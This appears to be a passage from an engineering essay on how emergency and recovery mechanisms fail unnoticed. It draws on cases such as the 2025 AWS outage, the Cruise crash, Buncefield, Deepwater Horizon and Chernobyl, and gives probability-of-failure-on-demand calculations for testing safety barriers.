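The next failure was in EC2, which rents virtual servers to customers. A management program holds a lease on each physical machine and uses DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. During the first failure, the leases gradually expired. Virtual servers that were already running kept working, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

When DynamoDB returned, the management program began to renew the leases. There were so many that attempts timed out, and each timeout added work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says there was "no established operational recovery procedure". After trying several remedies, engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and began to restart some of the management machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m., three hours after DynamoDB's recovery.

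The events closely fit the model of Huang and colleagues. Repairing DynamoDB removed the trigger, but timeouts and retries kept the overload going until the load was reduced. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer, had described this difficulty two years earlier in *The Hardest Problem* (2023), a set of conference slides: "Recovering from overload adds load."

The renewed leases then caused another backlog. EC2 could start new servers again, but the system that sends them their network settings had hours of delayed changes to process. Many new servers had no working connection, and settings took longer than normal to arrive until 10:36 a.m.

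AWS is now adding tests of the lease-recovery process to supplement its existing large-scale tests. It is also changing the network system to accept less new work as its queue grows. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining mathematical models, simulators and emulated services to predict when a service will become vulnerable, so that engineers can find such weaknesses before an outage.

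### Recovery actions based on a wrong diagnosis

The network backlog also set off a failover that removed healthy servers. AWS's load balancers spread traffic across many servers and regularly check their health. New servers were entering service before their network settings arrived, so they failed the check although nothing was wrong with them, then passed once the settings came. As a result, the load balancers kept removing servers and putting them back. The extra work slowed the checking system, and the delays caused automatic failovers that took still more capacity out of service. Some applications no longer had enough servers for their traffic.

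At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off automatic failover, which returned the healthy servers to service and ended the connection errors. AWS plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove through failover. The limit will restrict the damage from a wrong diagnosis without requiring a better health check.

*CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar mistake that spread an AWS outage on 30 July 2024. During a routine upgrade, a bug moved many little-used pieces of data onto a few servers, which then had to send unusually long status reports that arrived late. The management system treated the late reports as a sign of bad health, removed the servers as if they had died, and moved their data to others. Those servers then sent long reports too and were also removed. Qian and colleagues used fault injection to search five open-source systems for loops of this kind and found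 15, of which developers have confirmed five.

A contingency path can also fail to start because its trigger covers missing responses but not wrong ones. In October 2025, AWS's customer-support site successfully switched to another region. The site was built to bypass a service that holds account details if that service failed to respond. But the service responded with invalid data, so the bypass did not start and the site locked out legitimate customers.

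### The Cruise collision, October 2023

A wrong diagnosis is more dangerous when the recovery action is physical. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet.

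The pullover was a contingency path. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software selected a response after each collision based on factors such as the point of impact and apparent severity. In many cases the car would move out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. This time the software misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact, so it commanded the car to pull over.

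*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the event from reports that Cruise commissioned. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the pedestrian and began to move again about a twentieth of a second later. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software did not recognise that someone was trapped.

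Another contingency path limited the harm. The trapped pedestrian made a wheel slip, and the software responded by slowing the car to a stop. Without that response, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

The commissioned technical report identified no hardware or software failure, but Cruise still recalled the collision-detection software in 950 vehicles as defective. Koopman explains that a system can be inadequate for a situation even when every component works as specified. After a problem, a car tries to reach a stopped position that the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the definition does not require the risk to be as low as possible. Reaching the roadside reduces the risk of another crash, but it is the wrong goal if someone is under the car.

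Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without at least an instruction from the remote staff. Waiting would have blocked a lane for a short time, which is much less harmful than moving over a person. Waiting is riskier on a fast road, where a stationary car may be hit from behind.

After the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks searching past driving data and running simulations, and estimated that this kind of collision, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary driving would therefore have been a very slow way to find the flaw. Cruise then changed the software so that the car would have stayed still in the same circumstances.

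### Waymo and the San Francisco blackout, December 2025

Asking a person for help avoids some of these mistakes, but people are a shared resource too. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to proceed. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its operations, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

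Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but their requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could answer them, so cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. In a filing with the state regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in total and that just over 800 of its cars had entered the area, which means some cars stopped more than once.

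Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 70 assistants are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they can answer 140 a minute. Waits are short at 130 requests a minute, but at 160 the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, a car joins behind 600 others and waits more than four minutes. The rise from 130 to 160 is only 23%, yet a rehearsal at the lower rate would have given little warning of these delays.

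Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. By then its cars were obstructing the emergency services, whose staff called the company's hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, observed that some robotaxis also blocked one another. Freeing them could therefore require moving them in a particular order, which is difficult if the remote system treats each car as independent.

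Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". The distinction is useful because testing one car at one dark intersection would not have revealed the problem. Waymo has since begun sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also removes some human checks that the company once thought prudent. The published figures do not show how often those checks prevented a mistake.

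### Designs with no separate emergency mode

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by making the response to a failure part of normal operation. Gabrielson recommends turning a fallback into a failover that is always running. A service can run both mechanisms on every request and choose at random which answer to use, so that a defect in either one soon becomes visible. This roughly doubles the computing work if the two mechanisms need similar resources, and both must give answers good enough for everyday use. At Amazon in 2001, direct queries on this scale would have overloaded the database on the first day, so the engineers would have learned early that they could not rely on those queries.

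A related design is constant work, in which a system does the same amount of work whether or not something has failed. For example, a program can send every request to three servers and use the first two answers. If one server fails, the other two receive no more requests than before. The drawback is that the servers handle three requests even when one would have been enough.

Static stability means that a system can continue with what it already has when something it depends on fails. AWS gives programs on its virtual servers their access credentials in advance, and these remain valid for many hours. If the service that issues them breaks down, the programs can carry on without a fallback. Gabrielson similarly suggests that a program that must survive a memory shortage reserve at startup all the memory it will need.

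A statically stable system has to keep spare capacity or work from out-of-date information. Suppose an application needs six servers, spread over three data centres. To survive the loss of any one centre without starting new servers, its owner has to run three in each, or nine in total, which is 50% more. An owner who ran only six and planned to start replacements in an emergency could not have done so for much of 20 October 2025. Credentials that last for hours can keep a program running through an outage, but a thief who copies them may also be able to use them for hours.

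In 2003, George Candea and Armando Fox proposed crash-only software, which always stops by crashing and always starts by running its recovery code. Every routine restart therefore exercises that code. To make this safe, the program has to keep saving important data outside its own memory, which can slow its normal work. Other programs also have to tolerate its sudden disappearance, usually by retrying. If thousands of copies restart together, their recovery work can cause an overload.

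These designs expose defects that show up in ordinary use, but they don't guarantee a correct response to an unusual situation. Cruise's collision software could have handled minor side impacts every day and still failed to detect a person under the car. Two copies of the same program also have the same bugs.

Some fallbacks are unavoidable because no second copy of the normal mechanism can do the job. Passengers still need to find their gates when an airport's display boards go dark, and a driverless car still needs a way to respond when it can no longer drive normally. Gabrielson advises running essential software fallbacks in live service as often as possible.

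The database migration described earlier needs both kinds of protection. The company could keep the old server running and copy every new order to it, so that if the migration failed, it would only have to switch the website back. Unlike restoring a snapshot, this failover would not lose new orders. But if the agent deleted customer records by mistake, the copying process might delete them from the old server too. The company would then need the snapshot and a restore procedure it had practised.

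## Industrial safety barriers that had failed before they were needed

In factories, oil rigs and power stations, many contingency paths are equipment that engineers call safety barriers. Examples include a valve that can shut off an oil pipeline, a switch near the top of a fuel tank that stops the filling, and a diesel generator that starts when the mains supply fails.

If a shutdown valve closes when there is no danger (a spurious trip), production stops and staff notice at once. If it instead seizes open, the defect stays latent until the valve is needed or a proof test reveals it. In a proof test, someone orders the valve to close and checks that it does.

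### The probability of failure on demand

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a device does not work when it is needed. Since a demand can come at any time between two tests, engineers usually average the PFD over that interval.

Suppose that hidden failures occur at a constant rate of λ per year, that staff test the device every τ years, and that each test finds any failure, which staff repair at once. Just after a test, the chance of a hidden failure is zero. After *t* years it is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* while λ*t* is small. The chance therefore climbs in an almost straight line from zero to about λτ just before the next test, and its average is half of that:

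PFD ≈ λτ / 2

With λ = 0.02 a year, or one hidden failure in 50 years of service on average, yearly tests give a PFD of about 0.01. The device would fail in about 1 demand in 100. If nobody tests it for ten years, the average over that time is about 0.09, and by the end of the tenth year the chance that it has failed is 18%. (The short formula gives 0.10 here, slightly too high, because the line bends over long intervals.)

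Real equipment does not fit these assumptions. Valves wear, so the failure rate may rise with age. *Performance assessment of subsea safety systems subject to heterogeneous failure modes* describes models that allow for this, such as the Weibull distribution. Repairs also take time. If the plant keeps running for three months while staff wait for a new part, the device is unavailable for an extra 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005 of the time on average, which raises the PFD by half.

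### Tests that miss some failures

A test can also pass a device that doesn't work. At BP's Texas City refinery, technicians checked a high-level alarm every six months, usually by pushing its float up with a metal rod. The alarm did not sound in 2005 when the equipment overfilled and the refinery exploded. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found a defect in the float that had probably stopped the alarm from working. The test hid the defect because the rod lifted the float. The manufacturer recommended raising the liquid level instead, which would have tested the float as well.

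If a test finds only a share *c* of the possible failures, the rest remain until the owner replaces or fully overhauls the device, say every *T* years. The average then has two parts:

PFD ≈ *c*λτ/2 + (1 − *c*)λ*T*/2

With yearly tests that find 80% of failures and a full renewal every ten years, the PFD is 0.008 + 0.020 = 0.028. That is nearly three times the figure for a perfect test, and most of it comes from the 20% of failures that the test misses. In this case, improving the test would reduce the PFD more than testing more often. Monthly tests would reduce it only to about 0.021, while a yearly test that found 95% of failures would reduce it to about 0.015.

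### Two devices that share a cause of failure

Owners often install two devices where either one is enough. If the devices fail independently and staff test both at the same time each year, the chance that both have failed averages (λτ)²/3, or about 1 in 7,500. This is slightly higher than 0.01 × 0.01, because the chance that each device has failed is highest just before the test, which is the same time for both.

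Failures are seldom fully independent. Two valves may contain the same faulty seal, or one technician may make the same mistake on both. Engineers allow for such common-cause failures with the beta factor, β, which is the share of a device's failures that disable both devices together:

PFD ≈ βλτ/2 + ((1 − β)λτ)²/3

With β = 10%, the PFD is about 0.0011, or 1 in 900. The second device still helps a great deal, but the pair is about eight times as likely to fail as it would be if the devices failed independently. Shared causes account for roughly 90% of the remaining risk. A third device of the same kind would add little protection if the same causes disabled it too.

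### Buncefield, December 2005

Early on 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, and exploded. *Buncefield*, a report by the Competent Authority, the British regulators for major industrial hazards, explains how two layers of protection failed.

At 3:05 a.m. the gauge on a petrol tank stuck, so the control-room screen showed a steady level while the petrol kept rising. Three alarms set at different heights could not sound because they all relied on that gauge. A separate high-level switch should then have closed the pipeline valves and sounded its own alarm, but it didn't work either. Petrol began to spill at 5:37 a.m. and formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across. When someone pressed the fire alarm at 6:01, it started the firefighting water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. More than 40 people were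 injured, and the fire burned for five days.

The switch was designed to operate when the tank's floating lid rose far enough to lift a hanging weight. Raising a test lever on the switch had the same effect, and returning the lever to the horizontal put the switch back into service. The lever could also be lowered, which was meant for testing switches that guard against a low level. On this tank, leaving the lever down disabled the switch.

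A padlock was supposed to hold the switch's lever horizontal. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, did not explain this to the installer, Motherwell Control Systems, whose staff seem to have thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering. They installed the switch without the padlock on 1 July 2004. After periodic tests, they left the lever either in the lowered position or free to fall into it. The switch was therefore disabled, or at risk of becoming disabled, for the 17 months before the explosion.

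The periodic test could not reveal this defect, because raising the lever set off the alarm whether or not the lever had been down beforehand. The technician could then leave the switch disabled again. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, notes that the switch passed its maintenance tests, while operating staff said it did not work. A probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 calculated from those tests would have been wrong, since the actual probability was 1 whenever the lever was down.

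Someone who understood the lever could have found the problem by looking at it after each test. Lifting the weight with the lever where the technicians had left it would also have shown whether the switch worked. The site's safety report required a formal review before staff replaced critical equipment, but none took place when the switch was new. A reviewer might have asked then what the padlock was for. After the accident, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal.

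According to the European Commission Joint Research Centre, the tank's original switch from the early 1980s could not be checked at all. The new switch had a lever that made testing possible, but the lever also created a new way for the switch to fail.

Staff at the site were slow to deal even with failures they knew about. They knew by early April 2004 that the previous switch on this tank was not working, but they kept using the tank for nearly three months before the new switch arrived. They used another petrol tank without a working switch for at least nine months. The gauge stuck 14 times in the 15 weeks or so before the explosion, and nobody established why. The Competent Authority points out that the unreliable gauge and the disabled switch each made the site more dependent on the other. Motherwell maintained the gauge and had also installed the switch, so one contractor's weaknesses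 affected both layers of protection.

### The Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer, April 2010

Either of two control units could activate the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig's last safeguard against a blowout, but both had wiring faults. The rig was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. A blowout preventer, a tall stack of valves and steel rams, sat on top of the well on the seabed. Its blind shear ram was meant to cut through the drillpipe and seal the well. If the rig lost its electrical, communication and hydraulic lines to the preventer, a "deadman" system was meant to close this ram automatically.

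On 20 April 2010, oil and gas reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people. The explosions probably cut the lines and triggered the deadman system, but oil continued to flow into the sea. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board examined the two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod.

By the day of the accident, the blue pod's emergency battery could no longer open the valves that drive the ram. Some of the pod's wires were missing, broken or disconnected, so its electronics behaved as if the rig's power and communications had already failed. They connected the battery to the pod's pressure sensors, which slowly drained it.

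The yellow pod had a valve with two electromagnetic coils, so that either could open it if the other failed. One coil was wired backwards, so when both received power they cancelled each other out and the valve stayed shut. However, one of the coils depended on a weak battery, which probably gave out in the cold water near the seabed. This would have let the other coil open the valve alone, and the ram began to close.

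The ram still did not seal the well. The drillpipe had buckled and lay off-centre, where the blades could not fully cut it. The ram punctured the pipe instead, and oil and gas began to flow again.

This account contradicts earlier published theories, and the investigators consider it the most likely explanation but do not rule out all the others. Some earlier inquiries doubted that the deadman system had worked on 20 April. If the U.S. Chemical Safety Board is right, two correctly wired pods would not have stopped the spill, because the ram could not cut a pipe in that position. The ram also could not reliably cut the thicker pipe the crew had used for most of the drilling. The wiring faults may not explain this disaster, but they are still good evidence of how defects survive in safety equipment.

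The faults were at least 71 days old. The preventer went into service on the well on 8 February 2010, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Deepwater Horizon RBS 8D BOP MUX Control System Report* (2014). Nobody established when the wiring mistakes occurred, and they could be much older. The blue pod was last refurbished in early 2007. Its batteries dated from November that year according to court testimony, although the rig's owner, Transocean, gave a later date. The manufacturer, Cameron, recommended replacing the batteries after one year of operation.

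A test of the complete deadman system might have missed both wiring faults. If the blue pod's battery was still fresh, that pod could have closed the ram and the crew would have seen a successful test. More specific checks could have exposed each defect:

- **The blue pod's wiring.** Cameron's factory procedure tested each electronic module separately and cut the power and the hydraulic pressure in both orders. With this fault, cutting the pressure first would have started the deadman sequence too early.
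- **The yellow pod's valve.** Powering one coil at a time would have opened the valve as normal. Powering both together would have left it shut and revealed the mistake.
- **The batteries.** A badly drained battery of this type can show a nearly normal voltage when nothing is drawing current from it. Technicians needed to test it under a realistic load.

Transocean's 2002 instructions for rebuilding such valves included the test with both coils, but investigators found no record that anyone had performed it on this one. A 2007 form for the blue pod has initials beside each step of the factory test but lacks the usual signature, and the engineers who studied the pod could not explain how it had apparently passed.

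US rules did not require tests of the deadman system at the time. A 2003 study for the regulator had warned that "the only (and first) indication of unavailability is failure to operate when needed". The rules changed after the accident, but in 2014 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board warned that the new tests checked the system as a whole, so a preventer with the same faults could still pass. The second pod, included for reliability, also made a broken first pod harder to notice. The wiring mistakes were different, but both remained in place because of the same lack of separate testing.

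### How often barriers fail when tested

Norway publishes unusually detailed figures on offshore safety equipment. Oil companies report their routine test results to Havtil, the offshore safety regulator, which compares them with industry norms. The percentages below are averages across facilities, and each counts equally however many tests it runs.

| Barrier | Tests failed in 2025 | Long-run average | Industry norm |
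|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Gas detectors | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1% |
| Fire pumps (start test) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Deluge valves, which release water onto a fire | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1% |
| Blowdown valves, which release gas pressure | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1% |
| Shutdown valves on risers, the pipes up from the seabed | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1% |
| Safety valves inside wells | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2% |
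| Pressure relief valves | 2.5% | 2.3% | 4% |
| Blowout preventers | 0.6% | 1.0% | None |

Each test comes at the end of a test interval, when a hidden failure is most likely. The share of failed tests is therefore close to λτ, and the average PFD is about half of that. For riser shutdown valves, the long-run test failure share of 1.9% implies an average PFD of nearly 0.01. If operators test each valve once a year, the implied failure rate is about 0.019 a year, almost the same as the 0.02 in the worked example. If they test twice a year, the implied rate is twice as high.

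The riser valves have exceeded their 1% failure norm over the long run, but a single year's results are weaker evidence. In 2025, 9 of the 70 facilities that tested these valves were above the norm. They averaged only 19 tests each, so one failure was usually enough to exceed 1%. If every facility had run 19 tests and every valve had exactly a 1% chance of failing each test, about 12 facilities would still have recorded at least one failure.

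Late maintenance can make these figures worse by lengthening the time between tests. Havtil reports that the backlog of preventive maintenance on Norway's fixed facilities nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025. The backlog of the most safety-critical maintenance fell somewhat, but several facilities were still behind their own schedules for this work.

The figures include only failures that a test can find. The Buncefield switch would have counted as a pass. Likewise, the results for blowout preventers provide little evidence about whether the rams can cut pipe, because operators do not regularly test this. Cutting pipe can damage the rams. A Norwegian industry guideline sets a maximum PFD of 0.01 for sealing around a pipe or closing an open hole, but none for cutting the pipe and sealing the well.

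Emergency diesel generators at US nuclear plants allow a comparison between tests and real demands. Ma (2019), in *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, estimates a 0.28% chance that a generator fails to start and a 0.37% chance that it starts but fails to take up its load and run for the first hour. More than 95% of the demands behind such figures are tests, so Ma looked separately at unplanned demands since 2003 and found a number of failures consistent with the overall estimates. This is reassuring, although with so few real demands only a large difference would have been visible. A later edition of the study, from Idaho National Laboratory, found that both failure probabilities had fallen over the ten years to 2020.

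Ma estimates that after the first hour of running, a generator fails at a rate of 0.15% per hour, which adds about 1.1% over the remaining seven hours of an eight-hour emergency. Testing and maintenance keep a generator out of service 1.5% of the time. Together these figures give a chance of about 3% that a generator will not supply power for the full eight hours. Failure to start accounts for less than a tenth of that, so a test that only starts and stops the engine would leave most of the risk untested.

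## Testing an emergency shutdown system without causing the harm it prevents

A longer or more realistic test would reveal more hidden failures, but it can be costly or dangerous. To fully test an emergency shutdown valve on a gas pipeline, operators have to close it, which stops the plant, and stopping and restarting a plant has its own risks. Some tests would create the danger that the equipment guards against. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Testing and Maintenance*, note that nobody would want to test an offshore platform's fire detectors by starting a fire. Other tests would use up the equipment. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from the British safety regulator HSE, gives the example of canisters of powder that smother explosions.

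Engineers therefore rely mostly on tests that reproduce part of an emergency, and each method leaves certain failures hidden.

### Moving a valve part of the way

In a partial-stroke test, the control system closes a shutdown valve by about 15% or 20%, records the movement and opens it again. The partial movement is enough to show that the valve isn't stuck, and it doesn't disturb production.

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, estimate what such a test can find. The figures in their example come partly from a database of offshore equipment failures and partly from expert judgement:

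| Hidden failure | Share of all hidden failures | Proportion a partial stroke can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Valve does not start to move | 32% | 100% |
| Valve starts to close but stops short | 8% | 0% |
| Valve starts late | 16% | 100% |
| Valve closes too slowly | 24% | 70% |
| Closed valve leaks slightly | 12% | 0% |
| Closed valve leaks badly | 8% | 0% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 65%. The test result may also be wrong, for example if a faulty position sensor reports movement that did not happen. Rausand and Lundteigen allow for this with a checklist, on which the example test scores 89%. The test would therefore find about 58% of hidden failures (65% × 89%).

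The valve in the earlier example, with 0.02 hidden failures a year and yearly full tests, had a PFD of about 0.01. Adding a partial-stroke test every two months gives

PFD ≈ 0.58 × 0.02 × (1/6)/2 + 0.42 × 0.02 × 1/2 ≈ 0.005

This halves the probability of failure on demand (PFD). More frequent partial tests can't reduce the PFD below 0.0042, because only the full test detects the other 42% of failures.

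The owner could instead save money by doing the full test only every two years, which would keep the PFD just under 0.01. But Rausand and Lundteigen warn that a valve that seldom closes fully may become more likely to stop short or leak, and the calculated PFD would then be too low. The test equipment can also fail. If its timer does not reset, the valve may close completely and stop the plant.

A full-stroke test also misses some failures. *Why does my proof test coverage change with partial stroke testing*, from the consultancy exida, gives an example in which a full-stroke test finds 60% of hidden dangerous failures. If there are 100 such failures and partial-stroke tests have already found 40 of those 60, the full-stroke test finds only 20 of the remaining 60. Its coverage drops from 60% to 33%, but 40 failures stay hidden either way.

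### Testing the system in sections

A shutdown system usually consists of a sensor, a safety computer and a valve. Technicians can test them separately:

1. Apply a known pressure to the sensor and check the reading that the computer receives.
2. Feed a false high reading into the computer and check that it issues the command to close.
3. Issue that command from the computer and check that the valve moves.

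The sections need to overlap, because a sensor test that stopped at the sensor's own terminals would not detect a broken wire between the sensor and the computer. Technicians can usually do the first two steps while the plant runs, as long as another sensor remains in service. The third has to wait for a shutdown unless a partial stroke of the valve is enough.

Even tests of overlapping sections can miss a fault at the ends of the chain. A pressure sensor often connects to the process through a narrow tube, and a technician who applies pressure at the sensor will not discover a blocked tube. *Proof testing*, guidance posted on a forum for instrument engineers, therefore recommends occasional end-to-end tests that include these tubes.

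Testing each part separately may also miss a slow overall response. Suppose the plant is safe only if the valve closes within 10 seconds of a pressure rise. If the sensor takes 2 seconds, the computer takes 1 second and the valve takes 8 seconds, each time may look acceptable alone, but the total is 11 seconds.

### Taking one channel out of service

Many plants have several sensors for the same hazard, each with its own wiring. Engineers call each sensor and its wiring a channel. A common arrangement has three channels and shuts the plant down when any two detect danger. Technicians can bypass and test one channel while the other two continue monitoring the hazard.

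Bypassing one channel greatly weakens the protection. If each channel independently has a 1% chance of a hidden failure, the system with all three in use fails to respond about 3 times in 10,000. With one bypassed, both of the others have to work, and the chance of failure rises to about 2 in 100. The computer could instead shut the plant down when either remaining channel shows danger. That would be safer in an emergency, but a single false alarm would shut the plant down unnecessarily.

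Testing channels separately can reveal a failed one that a test of the whole system might miss, such as a miswired control pod on the Deepwater Horizon. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a similar problem with valves that two shutdown systems can close, each through its own control valve. When the main valve closes, staff can't always tell whether both control valves responded. Some companies delay one signal to see the effect of each.

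Owners can also test duplicate devices on different dates. If the tests are half an interval apart, the average chance that two independent devices have both failed falls from (λτ)²/3 to 5(λτ)²/24, which is 37.5% lower. A technician is also less likely to make the same mistake on both devices. However, the tests are harder to schedule, and Lundteigen and Rausand report that some engineers consider the method mainly of academic interest.

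### Simulations and planned shutdowns

A simulation sends the safety computer the readings it would receive in an emergency. It can expose mistakes in the computer's logic, including its response to several alarms at once, without endangering the plant. It cannot reveal a seized valve, and its results depend on how accurately the model represents the plant. Years after the Chernobyl accident, a Soviet commission that investigated it found that nobody had yet built a complete model for that type of reactor and checked it against experiments.

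During a planned shutdown, staff can close a valve completely, time it and measure leaks. This is the best opportunity to find the failures that a partial stroke misses, but shutdowns may be years apart. If technicians clean and lubricate the valve before they test it, they won't learn whether it would have worked before the maintenance.

### How often to test

Frequent testing has a cost even when every test goes well, because a device often cannot respond to an emergency while technicians are testing it. Suppose the plant keeps running and each test takes the device out of service for *d* years. With a test every τ years, the device is out of service for a share *d*/τ of the time. Adding the average chance of a hidden failure, λτ/2, gives the total unavailability:

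U = λτ/2 + *d*/τ

A longer interval allows more hidden failures but reduces the time lost to testing. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

λ/2 − *d*/τ² = 0, so τ = √(2*d*/λ)

If λ is 0.02 a year and a test takes 8 hours (0.00091 years), the best interval between tests is about 0.30 years, or 3.6 months.

| Test interval | Hidden failure | Out of service for testing | Total unavailability |
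|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.08% | 1.10% | 1.18% |
| 3.6 months | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.60% |
| 6 months | 0.50% | 0.18% | 0.68% |
| 1 year | 1.00% | 0.09% | 1.09% |

Monthly tests are slightly worse than yearly ones here. Small departures from the best interval matter little, which is useful because owners rarely know the failure rate precisely. If the true rate were four times as high, the best interval would be only half as long.

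In the MIT lecture notes *Reliability and Availability*, Golay accounts for repairs by adding the average repair time per test to the test duration, *d*. In the example, a device fails once in 10,000 hours on average, each test takes 25 hours, and 1% of tests lead to a 60-hour repair. The best interval between tests is then about 716 hours, or 30 days.

If the plant has to stop for the test, the device is not needed during the test, so *d* no longer measures lost protection. The owner then has to weigh the hidden failures against lost production and the risks of restarting. The formula also assumes that testing does no damage.

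### Tests that wear out the equipment

Emergency diesel generators at US nuclear plants show how testing can cause damage. *Item B-56* describes a review by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which found that the generators started on about 94% of demands, against a goal of 99% for new plants. A proposed interim programme would have required owners to test each generator at least once a month, and more often if it failed two or more times in 20 demands.

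A rule like this can penalise an adequate generator. One that starts 95% of the time has a 26% chance of failing at least twice in 20 attempts. If the tests also wear out the engine, extra tests will cause more failures, which will require more tests.

By July 1984, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had concluded that "cold fast start" tests were prematurely ageing the engines of emergency diesel generators at nuclear plants. These tests bring an idle engine to full speed within seconds, before oil has reached all its moving parts. In *Proposed Staff Actions to Improve and Maintain Diesel Generator Reliability* (1984), the NRC asked plants how they would reduce the number of these tests. Gustafson and Kotowski, in *Maintenance concepts for Emergency Diesel Generator sets in nuclear power plants*, also blamed rapid loading, short runs and long idle periods.

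But a real blackout can require a fast start without preparation, so gentler tests may miss failures that occur only in such starts. One utility, MP&L, proposed oiling the engine before planned starts while keeping some cold fast starts as a demonstration. The NRC later revised its guidance to eliminate cold fast starts and reduce the extra testing after failures. By then, reliability across the industry was about 98%. Gentler testing may have contributed, but a study the NRC commissioned on the causes of failure had also recommended other corrections.

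*Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks* (Kim, Martorell and colleagues, 1992) presents a method for comparing the risk from failures that a test detects with the risk that the test causes by wearing out equipment or accidentally forcing the reactor to shut down. A test makes the plant less safe if the second risk is larger. The paper applies the method to diesel generators, steam valves and the system that stops a turbine from spinning too fast.

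US regulation has since become more flexible. Plants can choose most of their own test intervals using an approved method set out by the nuclear industry's trade association (NEI, 2007).

### Three Mile Island's closed valves

Technicians can also leave equipment disabled after a test, as they did at Buncefield. On 28 March 1979, the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of water to the steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor. The emergency pumps started, but a closed valve on each of the two supply lines blocked the water. Staff had probably left the valves closed after a test two days earlier.

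An operator noticed within 14 seconds that the pumps were running, but missed two lights that showed the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other, according to the President's Commission inquiry quoted in Physics Today. Operators found and opened the valves eight minutes after the reactor shut down. The inquiry also found that staff did not systematically check valve positions when shifts changed.

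A relief valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor, which did far more damage than the lack of water from the pumps. Still, for eight minutes, pumps in working order could not deliver water.

Testing more often does little to reduce this kind of error. If 1 test in 100 leaves a device disabled until the next test, the device will be disabled 1% of the time, whether the tests are monthly or yearly. In the worked example above, this would add more unavailability than the 0.60% from hidden failures and testing time combined. Golay describes human errors as typically the most important contribution to unavailability. Having a second person check the valves after each test may therefore reduce unavailability more than improving the test interval.

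### The Chernobyl test

The test that preceded the Chernobyl disaster was meant to check a contingency path. If the reactor lost outside power, its cooling pumps would need electricity until the diesel generators took over. The designers planned to draw that electricity from the turbine, which keeps spinning for a while after its steam supply stops.

According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, Unit 4 entered service in December 1983 without a test of this arrangement. A 1982 test on Unit 3 had already shown that the turbine could not supply suitable power for long enough, and engineers tried improved equipment in 1984 and 1985.

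The plan for the next test, on 25 and 26 April 1986, specified a reactor power of 700 MW. The regional grid controller asked for a delay, so the reactor ran at half power for about 11 hours with its emergency cooling system switched off for the test. When operators reduced the power further, it dropped to 30 MW. They could raise it only to 200 MW, but they went ahead with the test. By then they had withdrawn almost all the control rods, which slow the nuclear reaction, and the reactor was highly unstable.

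The test at Chernobyl began at 1:23:04 a.m. Thirty-six seconds later, someone pressed the emergency shutdown button, which sent the control rods back into the reactor. Each rod had a length of graphite below the part that absorbs neutrons. As a fully withdrawn rod began to descend, the graphite pushed out water that had been absorbing some neutrons at the bottom of the core, so the reaction there briefly sped up. Within nine seconds of the button press, instruments signalled a ruptured fuel channel.

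Staff at another plant, Ignalina in Lithuania, had discovered this defect in 1983. The chief designer informed other plants and promised changes but never made them, apparently because many people believed the dangerous conditions would not occur. The IAEA's advisers are not certain what started the power surge, but they think the rods were probably a decisive factor. They do not think switching off the emergency cooling affected the accident.

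The Soviet commission had no objection to testing the arrangement under realistic conditions, but blamed the planners' ignorance of how the reactor would behave. Soviet rules did not require the plant's managers to get approval for such a test from the reactor's designers or the regulator, who might have recognised the danger. The IAEA's advisers also criticise the staff for changing the conditions on the spot when the reactor could not reach the planned power, instead of stopping and having the changes reviewed.

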